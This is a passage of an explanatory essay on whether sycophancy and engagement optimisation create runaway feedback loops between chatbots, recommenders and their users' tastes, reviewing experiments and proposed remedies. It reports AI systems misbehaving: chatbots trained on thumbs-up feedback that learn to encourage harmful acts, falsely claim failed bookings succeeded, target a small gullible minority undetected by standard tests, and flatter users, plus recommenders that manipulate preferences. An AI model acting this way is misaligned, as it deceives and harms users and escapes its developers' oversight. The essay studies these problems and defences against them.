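Adding a profile increased agreement by 7 points, but a single increase is not a runaway. In a runaway, the extra agreement would change the user so much that the next update to her profile added more than 7 points, and the one after that added even more. The experiment couldn't test this because its profiles never changed, each model answered only once, and the invented users had no tastes of their own.

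The same experiment suggests another possible loop, which doesn't require memory. Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, but with only 14% from users who seemed open to it. Cheng and colleagues found that talking to a sycophantic model made people surer that they were right. If people who are surer also sound less open, they will get more agreement the next time they ask, which could make them surer still. This would resemble the loops in belief more than Fisher's process, because people would become more certain without necessarily liking agreement more.

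OpenAI's new controls for warmth and enthusiasm may make it simpler to look for changing tastes. Each setting shows roughly how much of a trait a user wants, and the company can follow the same user for months. If users who started with a warm setting kept turning it up, while similar users who started with a cooler one did not, that would suggest that exposure to warmth makes people want more of it. To rule out chase-away selection, OpenAI would also have to ask users how much they enjoyed the warmer answers.

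## Has engagement optimisation behaved like a runaway?

Engagement optimisation has not clearly behaved like a runaway, although parts of the feedback loop exist. Systems that select posts and videos for clicks and viewing time change what people see, and what people click on quickly affects what they see next. There is less evidence that their tastes change in between. Experiments lasting from under half an hour to three months have found little or no effect on political attitudes, though these are not quite the same as tastes. For chatbots, the most detailed evidence comes from simulated users.

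### How engagement differs from ratings

Engagement records what a user does, so it can differ from a rating, which records what she thinks of an answer. A programmer may send ten messages because she is enjoying the conversation or because the first nine answers were wrong, and a company that rewards long sessions would reward both kinds of session.

Engagement could still drive a stronger feedback loop than ratings do. Users who never click thumbs-up still send messages, leave and come back, so the company gets continuous data from everyone. Engagement also has no obvious ceiling. A user can give an answer only one thumbs-up but can talk for two hours instead of one, so strengthening a trait may keep increasing the reward.

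Heavy users supply most of this data, though. Suppose 90 people send a chatbot ten messages a day and ten people send it 100. The ten heavy users send 1,000 of the 1,900 daily messages, or 53%. If a more flattering version doubles their messages and leaves everyone else's unchanged, their share rises to 69%. If they are also the people who like flattery most, the company's data will show a growing taste for flattery even though nobody's taste has changed. In the Price equation, this increase is part of the selection term, and it stops once the heavy users send nearly all the messages.

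A constant stream of data also lets developers update a system more often. In the two-equation model, faster training speeds up a runaway but doesn't lower the threshold for one.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) measured how far engagement and stated preferences diverge on Twitter. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting behaviour such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They then asked the users whether they wanted to see tweets like these.

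The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than the latest tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. Users valued the algorithm's selection only slightly more than the latest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, and valued its political tweets less, by 0.18. Yet Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the platform when the algorithm ranked their tweets.

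Only the preference that the system selects on matters for a runaway. Unlike hens, people can state preferences that differ from their choices. A trait could therefore run away through people's clicks even if they said in every survey that they wanted less of it.

The audit is good evidence that selecting for engagement changes what people see. But it compared tweets at one moment, so it can't show whether anger was growing or whether anyone had come to like it more. Milli and colleagues point out that people may learn to write the kind of tweets the algorithm promotes. The latest tweets would then become angrier too, and the comparison would understate the algorithm's total effect.

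Ranking by stated preferences also has drawbacks. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked people's tweets by what each person said they wanted to see, hostility fell almost entirely because people saw fewer attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

### A chatbot trained on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) simulated a developer who repeatedly trains a chatbot on its own users' reactions. The reactions were thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks rather than session length, but like engagement data, they came from the users themselves. In each round, language models played the users and rated the chatbot's answers. The researchers then trained the chatbot to give more answers like those that earned a thumbs-up.

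They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had been through safety training, and tried four situations:

- **Therapy.** Users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and liked answers that supported them. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- **Booking.** Users asked for a ticket, but the booking tool failed without their seeing it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.
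- **Advice.** Users weren't sure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- **Politics.** Users asked questions that revealed their opinions. The chatbot learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme ones.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, developed it too.

The researchers then ran a more realistic version of the therapy test, in which most simulated users preferred sound advice and only a minority rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. The minority's background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the majority's suggested independence. Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encouraged only them. It still did so in a version of the test that didn't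 describe them as gullible.

Such a change can be hard to see in an average. If the chatbot went from never encouraging the 2% to encouraging them 90% of the time, its average rate across all users would rise by only 1.8 percentage points. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between the original chatbot and the one that had learned to target these users. By contrast, OpenAI's April 2025 update, which also rewarded thumbs-up clicks, made GPT-4o so openly flattering that users noticed within days.

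Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety data into the training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, which could make a developer think the problem had gone away.

They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking test the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead talked users out of their trips, which is harder to detect. In the therapy and politics tests, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through.

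The experiment is evidence that users' reactions can change a model in ways that developers may not see. It contains no evidence that a model changes users' tastes, because the researchers' instructions fixed what the simulated users liked. The advice test comes closest, because simulated users who took the harmful action had a good experience and then rated the chatbot more generously, so it could get higher ratings by changing what they did. But the researchers built that reaction into the simulation and call the set-up unrealistic.

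They defend the simulation by arguing that only a few real users need to react in this way for a chatbot to learn to target them. This seems right for targeting, but a runaway would also require those users to like each version's encouragement more than the previous version's.

### When does interest run away?

Recommender systems have been through many more rounds of this loop than chatbots have, and researchers have worked out when it could make a user's interest grow without limit. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, analyse a user's interest, $\mu$, in one item or category, such as cookery videos. Negative values mean dislike. In the simplest version, each time she sees the item her interest changes by

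$$\mu_{t+1} = (1+k)\,\mu_t + b$$

where $k$ is how strongly her present interest feeds on itself and $b$ is a constant push up or down. If $k$ is between −2 and 0, her interest settles at $-b/k$. If $k$ is positive, it moves away from that value at an exponential rate.

Suppose $k = 0.05$ and $b = -0.05$, so the dividing line is 1. A user who starts at 1.1 reaches about 2.1 after seeing the item 50 times and 14 after 100. A user who starts at 0.9 comes to dislike the item, falling to about −0.1 after 50 times and −12 after 100. In Lande's equations, a small initial difference can also lead to a runaway in either direction.

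Jiang and colleagues also let chance affect each step. Interest is then certain to run away permanently if the size of each step is limited and if, on average, interest rises by at least some minimum amount when it is high enough and falls by at least some minimum amount when it is low enough.

They also give a weaker definition of runaway, which requires only that interest sometimes goes beyond any given limit. The conditions for this are mild, but the result is weak. A taste that nearly always returns to normal can meet them if it always has some chance, however small, of moving further away. A user with such a taste might take longer than a lifetime to reach an extreme.

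In this model, only the user's taste runs away. Cookery videos, for example, stay the same while the user's interest in them grows. The recommender doesn't need to learn, because showing items at random would also make interest run away, only more slowly. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the user's own dynamics determine whether interest runs away, while the recommender can speed it up or slow it down.

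In the main simulation, a recommender chose five items out of 100 at each of 5,000 steps. Clicking on an item could strengthen the user's interest in it, and ignoring it could weaken that interest. Every recommender designed to predict the user's interests soon narrowed both its recommendations and the user's strongest interests to about five items.

A recommender that knew the user's interests exactly caused a faster runaway than two that had to learn them from clicks. Adding a little random noise to its choices made the runaway faster still, because it then sometimes recommended items that were more habit-forming than the items it ranked highest. Larger amounts of noise slowed the runaway.

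Such a runaway would be hard to see in click data. In the simulation, a user with an interest of 5 already clicks on an item 99.3% of the time, so clicks would barely change if her interest rose to 50.

A steady supply of new items stopped the runaway in some recommenders. That remedy is harder to apply to a chatbot's traits. A recommender can show a user a new video every day, but a chatbot that tends to flatter will do so whatever the topic.

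In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) object that the recommender in Jiang and colleagues' model learns nothing about similar items from a user's reaction to one item. In their own model, the recommender uses lists of features for the user and every item to predict how likely she is to enjoy each item. They assume she is a little keener than predicted on items she is likely to enjoy, and a little less keen on the rest.

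When the recommender corrects its estimate of a user's tastes, she is again keener than it predicts. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that the estimate therefore becomes more extreme in every round, provided the items are varied enough. This happens however small the effect of exposure is, because nothing in the model pulls her tastes back.

The process is still not a runaway in Mead and Arnold's strict sense, because it slows down. For a moderately impressionable user, items that the recommender gives a 67% chance of success succeed about 83% of the time, but when the prediction reaches 95%, the actual success rate is only about 0.003 percentage points higher. The result also depends on the assumption that the user's taste stays ahead of the prediction, which the researchers did not test on real people.

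Simulations with this model suggest how a user might reach extreme material. Even when only one item in 1,000 was problematic, the recommender became steadily more likely to show such items to a user who was inclined to like them. Milder items with similar features served as a "bridge" to them.

### Rewards for changing tastes

Rewarding return visits differs from rewarding session length because a later reward can depend on the user's later tastes. An answer scores higher on the current session by appealing to the tastes the user already has, but if the company rewards visits over the next month, the answer can also score higher by making her fonder of the chatbot. According to *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), training a recommender for long-term results creates an incentive to manipulate users' preferences, though even systems trained for immediate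 results can shift them.

In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, one extreme recommender ignored the user's current interests and picked the items that would strengthen them fastest. It produced the most engagement in the long run and the fastest runaway.

In Fisher's process, long tails spread because hens already like them, and the stronger preference in the next generation is a by-product. A system trained on return visits could go further and select for the change in taste itself. For chatbots, this danger is still mostly theoretical. When Williams and colleagues tried to train chatbots on conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable, and harmful behaviour was not significantly more common than with one or two steps.

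### Do recommendations change what people like?

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 participants in total. In three of them, participants used a copy of YouTube's interface to watch up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage, choosing each next video from four recommendations. Some participants saw two recommendations supporting each side, while others saw three that took the same side as the video they had just watched.

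Compared with balanced recommendations, the slanted ones led liberals to choose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often and conservatives to choose them 12 points less often. But people picking at random would have shown a difference of about 12 points because of what was on offer. The choices are therefore not evidence that a taste for one-sided videos was growing during the session.

Most groups' opinions on the two policies did not detectably change. The exceptions came from one of the minimum-wage experiments, where slanted recommendations shifted opinions in a conservative direction, by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 among conservatives and by 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video. In the fourth experiment, people watched fixed sequences of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme, and neither type of sequence had a substantial effect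 on their opinions.

The average session lasted 23 minutes, so the experiments provide little evidence about the effects of years of use. They could also have missed an effect on a small group of susceptible people, such as the 2% in Williams and colleagues' simulation. If 2% of participants had moved by half the scale and nobody else had moved, the average would have changed by only 0.01, less than the 0.02 to 0.04 that the first three experiments could reliably detect.

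Longer studies have also found little effect. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Guess and colleagues of the ranking algorithms on Facebook and Instagram, which found no significant effect on hostility between political camps, measured between two weeks and three months after the study began. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users in which nudges led them to watch more balanced news without detectably changing their attitudes.

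All this is better evidence about opinions than about tastes. Someone might come to enjoy angry videos about gun control without changing their mind about the issue. To measure a change in taste, researchers would have to give some people slanted recommendations and others balanced ones for months, then give everyone the same balanced recommendations and see whether the first group still chose more one-sided videos.

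In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West contrast two kinds of evidence on whether recommendations become more extreme as people follow them. Automated accounts that blindly follow recommendations reach increasingly partisan, conspiratorial or false content, but records of real users suggest that people mostly reach extreme content in other ways, such as from other websites. The automated accounts have no tastes of their own, so their paths show what the system offers but not what people come to want.

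In Liu and colleagues' YouTube data, extreme videos led to slightly more moderate recommendations, the opposite of the "bridge" in Kalimeris and colleagues' simulation. But YouTube had changed its algorithm in 2019, partly in response to earlier criticism, so the platform may have behaved differently before then.

YouTube's recommendations seem to respond quickly to users' latest behaviour. Liu and colleagues describe a study by Hosseinmardi and colleagues in which automated accounts began with the viewing history of real people who watched extremist videos. When the accounts switched to moderate videos, the recommendations soon stopped reflecting the old history. A change in taste would therefore probably affect recommendations soon, but they would adjust just as readily if the new taste faded.

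A field experiment at Facebook shows how hard it is to separate these steps. Kalimeris and colleagues found users who had borderline nudity in more than a quarter of the videos they saw in a week. Facebook cut such videos' ranking scores by 90% for 37,000 of these users and left the scores unchanged for another 37,000. Over three weeks, the first group saw fewer and fewer of these videos compared with the second, and its overall interaction with content, such as likes and comments, rose by up to 2%.

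The gap could have widened because people were losing their taste for the videos. It could also have widened without any change in taste, since people who see fewer of these videos click on fewer, and the recommender then learns to show them even fewer. The rise in likes and comments at least suggests that the original ranking had been showing these users more borderline videos than they wanted.

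### Engagement in chatbots and companion apps

Developers can let engagement influence a chatbot without training on it directly. OpenAI looks at "usage patterns" when it tests a candidate model before launch, so a version that people use more may have a better chance of release. This selects for engagement much more weakly than training would, because a company compares only a few candidate models at a time, while training can compare many thousands of answers.

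Williams and colleagues cite several reports, including a 2023 paper by Irvine and colleagues, as evidence that some developers were already repeatedly deploying and retraining their models by 2024. They also note that training for engagement serves companies' commercial interests and that user data is free to collect. None of this shows that such training has changed anyone's tastes.

The choice of signal could matter most for companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. In Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, the friendlier models lost most of their lead in ratings but left people more inclined to seek AI companionship, so a companion app optimised for ratings could develop differently from one optimised for return visits. The trial couldn't show whether people would have returned more often to the friendlier models, because everyone followed the same schedule of conversations.

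## What would keep the loop from running away?

A runaway between chatbots and their users would stop if any one part of the loop became weak enough. Developers can penalise the trait, change who gives the ratings or when, or refuse to reward the chatbot for changing users' tastes. Users may also lose their taste for flattery on their own. The evidence for these remedies comes mostly from mathematics, simulations and one experiment with shoppers, because nobody has tested them on a real runaway.

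### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to preference training that would stop it from making a model more sycophantic. Suppose a user is mistaken about something, and before training the model agrees with her in a share $p$ of its answers. Training multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{\kappa r}/Z$, as before. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{\kappa r}$ over the answers that agree with her, and $m_0$ the average over those that correct her. After training, the share of agreeing answers is

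$$q^* = \frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

which is larger than $p$ if $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$.

We want a model that agrees no more often than $p$ but otherwise stays as close as possible to the trained one. Shapira and colleagues measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D$, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If a model $\pi$ agrees in a share $q$ of its answers, its divergence from the trained model $\pi^*$ is

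$$D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) = D(q\,\|\,q^*) + q\,D(\pi_1\,\|\,\pi_1^*) + (1-q)\,D(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_0^*)$$

The term $D(q\,\|\,q^*)$ compares how often the two models agree with the user. The other terms compare which agreeing answers ($\pi_1$) and which corrections ($\pi_0$) they give. Those terms are zero if the new model keeps the trained model's choices within each group. $D(q\,\|\,q^*)$ shrinks as $q$ approaches $q^*$, so the best permitted value is $q = p$.

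The correction therefore has to make every agreeing answer less likely by the same factor, relative to the corrections. Subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of each agreeing answer does this. It multiplies $m_1$ by $e^{-\kappa\lambda}$, and the product equals $m_0$ when

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

If $m_1$ is no larger than $m_0$, the model needs no penalty.

In an earlier example, raters preferred agreeing answers 60% of the time, and each round of training multiplied the odds of agreement by 1.5. With a penalty of about 0.41, a model that starts at 5% agreement stays at 5%. The model can still learn which corrections people find clearest, because the penalty is the same for all corrections.

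But the penalty has to change as users' tastes change. If using the chatbot raises the raters' preference from 60% to 70%, the penalty should rise to 0.85. With the old penalty, each round would again multiply the odds of agreement by about 1.56.

A fixed penalty doesn't change the threshold for a runaway in the two-equation model either, because it subtracts the same amount however flattering the chatbot becomes. In that model's runaway case, a fixed penalty of 0.5 reduces the flattery reached after 50 rounds from 127 to 64, but flattery still grows by about 8% a round. Recalculating the penalty every round would stop the runaway by holding flattery constant, because a constant amount of flattery can strengthen the taste only up to a limit.

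Shapira and colleagues have not tested their correction, but they cite experiments in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement score from the reward when a reward model picked the best of several answers. The correction needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and it's often hard to tell neutrality from a soft endorsement. A model trained against a faulty detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

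A separate penalty for every prompt would take too many resources, so developers would probably use one penalty for all of them. Agreement could then stay flat on average while rising on the prompts where raters favour it most. The penalty also only prevents agreement from increasing, so a model that was already sycophantic before preference training, as Yang and colleagues' models were, would stay that way.

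### Rules and accuracy rewards

Because the bias that Shapira and colleagues analyse comes from human preferences, they see reason to take more feedback from written rules or other models. A rule might require the chatbot to correct factual mistakes even when the user seems attached to them. Such a rule would help restrain the loop because it doesn't weaken when users' tastes change.

However, the judge that applies the rule is often a language model that may itself have learned from human ratings. The choice of rules also matters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' AI judge rewarded values such as supportiveness, which gradually increased inappropriate agreement. OpenAI was already rewarding correct answers and compliance with its published rules when it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

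Accuracy rewards can reduce the variation that ratings act on. If a model gives the right answer whatever the user believes, ratings have almost no answers that shift toward the user's belief to amplify. But accuracy rewards can also teach a less capable model to copy users who are usually right, as in the wrong-hint experiment. They also don't cover questions that no program can check, such as whether a woman was right to be angry with her sister.

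### Raters outside the loop

A company could train only on ratings from hired experts, or keep using ratings from several years ago. In the two-equation model's runaway case, if the raters' taste stays at 1, flattery stops rising at 2 however strongly the chatbot changes its users' taste. The users' taste still rises to 3, but it no longer affects training.

Raters whose tastes no chatbot has influenced are becoming hard to find, since almost everyone in PRISM-X had used a language model by 2025. Old ratings avoid this problem, but they don't cover newer models' answers, so the reward model's mistakes about those answers go uncorrected.

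Frozen ratings can also preserve a bad taste. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a hypothetical therapy chatbot trained on a single record of what a user, Charlie, wants. If Charlie endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought when the record was made, the chatbot may keep encouraging them, even though he would otherwise have come to question them. Asking Charlie again may not help, because the chatbot may already have kept his preferences from changing.

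Keeping users' ratings out of training wouldn't fully break the loop, because A/B tests and complaints also influence which version a company releases. Personalisation can restart the loop for each user, since a model can adapt through memory without being retrained. A company could ignore all these signals, but it also relies on them to learn that something has gone wrong, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

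### Ratings after the consequences

People usually rate advice before they know how it turned out, so a chatbot can earn a better rating by making them too optimistic. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tried giving raters hindsight. In its main test, a chatbot advised a shopper who needed, for example, a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot could see each product's features but the shopper couldn't.

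The researchers trained one chatbot on ratings given just after the shopper's decision, and another on ratings from judges who first learned some of the consequences, such as whether the television really had 8K resolution. Language models played the shoppers and judges during training and simulated the outcomes. Even if the simulation is imperfect, the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the facts in a conversation that the simulator never sees.

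Then 200 people tried the results, half with each chatbot.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning it (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

At first, people were about equally happy with both chatbots, and only the outcome showed that one had given much worse advice. This is good evidence that immediate ratings can reward misleading answers, at least from the small Llama model in the study.

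The effect on sycophancy was much smaller. On a separate benchmark, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, compared with 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after training with hindsight. The training covered only shopping, so a larger change might have been surprising.

Outside shopping, users may never see the harm bad advice does. A woman whose chatbot always takes her side may slowly lose touch with her sister and never connect the two. Even in the experiment, people who bought nothing received no further information, so anyone the chatbot had talked out of a good purchase wouldn't have known. Anderson and colleagues, who want chatbots trained for long-term well-being, point out that companies rarely observe what happens after a conversation. The longer the effects of advice take to appear, the sparser and noisier the feedback becomes, and training drifts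 towards whatever signal is plentiful.

Ratings given in hindsight can correct a user's mistaken expectations but not a change in taste, because the user judges by the new taste. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who doesn't want a recommender to show him conspiracy theories. If it does so anyway, he comes to believe them and wants more, and at the end he approves of everything the recommender did. Similarly, someone who has come to love flattery may look back on a year of it with pleasure. Hindsight ratings should therefore work best against flattery that leads to visible mistakes, and worst against the change in taste that a runaway depends on.

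### Users who lose the taste

In the two-equation model, the runaway case would settle if users lost more than 40% of their acquired taste each round instead of 20%. Several things could speed up this loss.

One check on the loop is users finding out how flattery has hurt them, much as the shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study found out how misleading advice had hurt them. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar effect with clickbait, which gets clicks at first but makes users trust later recommendations less. Flattery is harder to detect than a false claim about a television, though, because users can mistake it for fairness.

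Habituation may also help, as it did with the friendlier models in Kirk and colleagues' trial. But if a company responds with stronger compliments, flattery can keep growing through the chase-away process.

Labeling answers as AI-written seems to be a weak remedy, since it barely changed their influence in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. A notice showing how often the chatbot takes the user's side might be more useful. If it does so in nine quarrels out of ten, its support is almost no evidence of who was right, though the user might still enjoy it.

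Users can compare a chatbot's answers with those of friends and other chatbots. A user could also describe the quarrel from her sister's point of view and see whether the verdict changes. But friends may offer less protection just when she needs it if the chatbot also makes her less satisfied with other people, as in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial. A second chatbot helps only if it behaves differently, which is less likely if its developers trained it on the first one's answers.

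### Penalising changes in taste

Developers could also try to remove the reward for changing users. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested this on simulated users. An item's features, $x_t$, and a user's taste, $u_t$, are lists of numbers, and their product measures how much the item engages her. The penalised recommender maximises the sum over time of

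$$u_t \cdot x_t + u_0 \cdot x_t + u_t^{\text{rand}} \cdot x_t$$

Here $u_0$ is her taste at the start, and $u_t^{\text{rand}}$ is the taste she would have by now if her recommendations had been random. An item that appeals to her only because the recommender has changed her scores high on $u_t \cdot x_t$ and low on the other terms.

The researchers trained recommenders with and without the extra terms. "Short-term" recommenders considered only the next choice, while "long-term" ones planned ahead.

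| Engagement judged by | Short-term, no penalty | Long-term, no penalty | Short-term, penalised | Long-term, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current taste | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Starting taste | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Taste after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender won the most engagement by pushing users towards tastes that were easier to satisfy. Judged by their original tastes, what users ended up choosing had slightly negative value. The penalty raised the total from 6.33 to 16.05, but training maximised this total, so an increase is unsurprising. The drop in engagement is more informative. It was 30% compared with the long-term recommender without a penalty, but only about 8% compared with the short-term one.

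Real companies can't observe tastes directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from 10,000 records of what users saw and chose. The model overestimated the total for the unpenalised long-term recommender trained using it, giving 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. It still ranked the penalised recommender higher, which is what a developer would most need to know. But these users followed a rule that the researchers chose, in a setting where a recommender could gain by changing tastes, and real people may be much harder to predict.

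A chatbot would need a different baseline, because nobody would use one that gave random answers. A company could randomly assign some people to an older or plainer version and compare them with its other users, which would amount to measuring $\Psi$.

A simpler option is to reward only the present answer, so that the chatbot gains nothing from a user's later tastes. In Carroll and colleagues' 2024 example, a recommender that turns a user named Bob into a conspiracy theorist loses 100 points at first and gains 100 at each later step, so only one that plans at least three steps ahead has a reason to do it. But clickbait is rewarded immediately, so rewarding only the present answer encourages it. A chatbot trained this way could also still change its users' tastes as a by-product, as in Fisher's process.

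### Does competition help?

If one company accepts a 30% fall in engagement to protect its users' tastes and its rival doesn't, the rival may take its customers. Anderson and colleagues note that usage-based pricing and customer retention targets reward continued use even when people would be better off using the product less.

Liang and colleagues' results are more encouraging. Their honest chatbot had almost the same immediate ratings as the misleading one, so it would have been at little disadvantage if the two had competed on those ratings. More of its customers would probably also have returned, because far fewer of them regretted their decisions.

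Whether competition discourages flattery probably depends on whether customers can see the harm it does. A business that buys a coding assistant can count the bugs in its code, but someone who uses a companion app can't compare her friendships with the ones she would have had without it.

Competition could also sort users by taste. If the people who most enjoy flattery leave a company that limits it for one that limits it less, a runaway could continue at the second company while the average chatbot hardly changed.

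Anderson and colleagues propose a compromise in which every provider offers at least one optional mode trained for long-term well-being. Users could choose a "concierge" that does what they ask, a "collaborator" that thinks with them or a "coach" that challenges them. But people with the strongest taste for flattery seem least likely to choose the coach.

### Who decides that a taste has become worse?

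These remedies favour different versions of the same person's taste. Frozen ratings favour the taste she started with, hindsight favours the taste she ends up with, and the penalty on induced change gives weight to the taste she would have had without the system. Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight ways of choosing which version's preferences count, and find that each can either encourage unwanted influence or be so cautious that the best action is often to do nothing.

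A changed taste isn't necessarily worse. A new writer who spends months with a frank chatbot may come to prefer blunt criticism and be glad of the change. A penalty on induced change would still apply to the chatbot. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists learning and reflection among the ordinary causes of preference change, and notes that avoiding manipulation requires distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate change.

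We can't draw that line with mathematics alone. If we replaced Bob's conspiracy theories with difficult music that he would learn to love, every number in the example could stay the same, but most of us would feel differently about the recommender.

The cause of a change also affects what developers should do about it. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests reweighting the data when people's moral preferences have legitimately changed, and using methods that tolerate noise when their answers merely fluctuate. Both require knowing why the answers changed, and a company that sees only ratings usually won't know that.

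*Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives criteria for judging whether a chatbot has distorted a user's values in a real conversation. The user must connect her regret or discomfort to the AI's influence, for example by saying that it talked her into a moral position. This requirement avoids blaming the chatbot for every change of mind. But a user who has come to love flattery may have no regrets, so the criteria would miss the most successful cases of influence.

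People can also have preferences about how their preferences change, as Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recognising the importance of preference change*. A company could ask new users whether they want to get better at taking criticism, or whether they would mind needing more praise over time. Asking gives a user's earlier self some say without freezing her tastes, but it doesn't settle every conflict. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order some. It isn't obvious which instruction the assistant should follow.

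Their most cautious proposal requires an AI to be at least as good as having no AI, judged by every taste the user might come to have. A polite, accurate correction might pass this test. Empty flattery would fail if any of those tastes would lead the user to prefer having no chatbot. But a single extreme taste could also rule out nearly everything useful.

A company that profits from a taste is a poor judge of whether the taste is harmful. The user has a better claim to decide, and Anderson and colleagues want her to be able to overrule a chatbot that challenges her, partly because heavy-handed guidance can provoke resistance. Her claim is strongest on style, such as whether she likes jokes or a warm tone, and weaker when the chatbot's agreement affects someone else, like the sister who never gets an apology. A company could let users set the chatbot's warmth and still keep it from endorsing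 false or unfair statements, but training would have to separate two traits that increased together in Kirk and colleagues' model.
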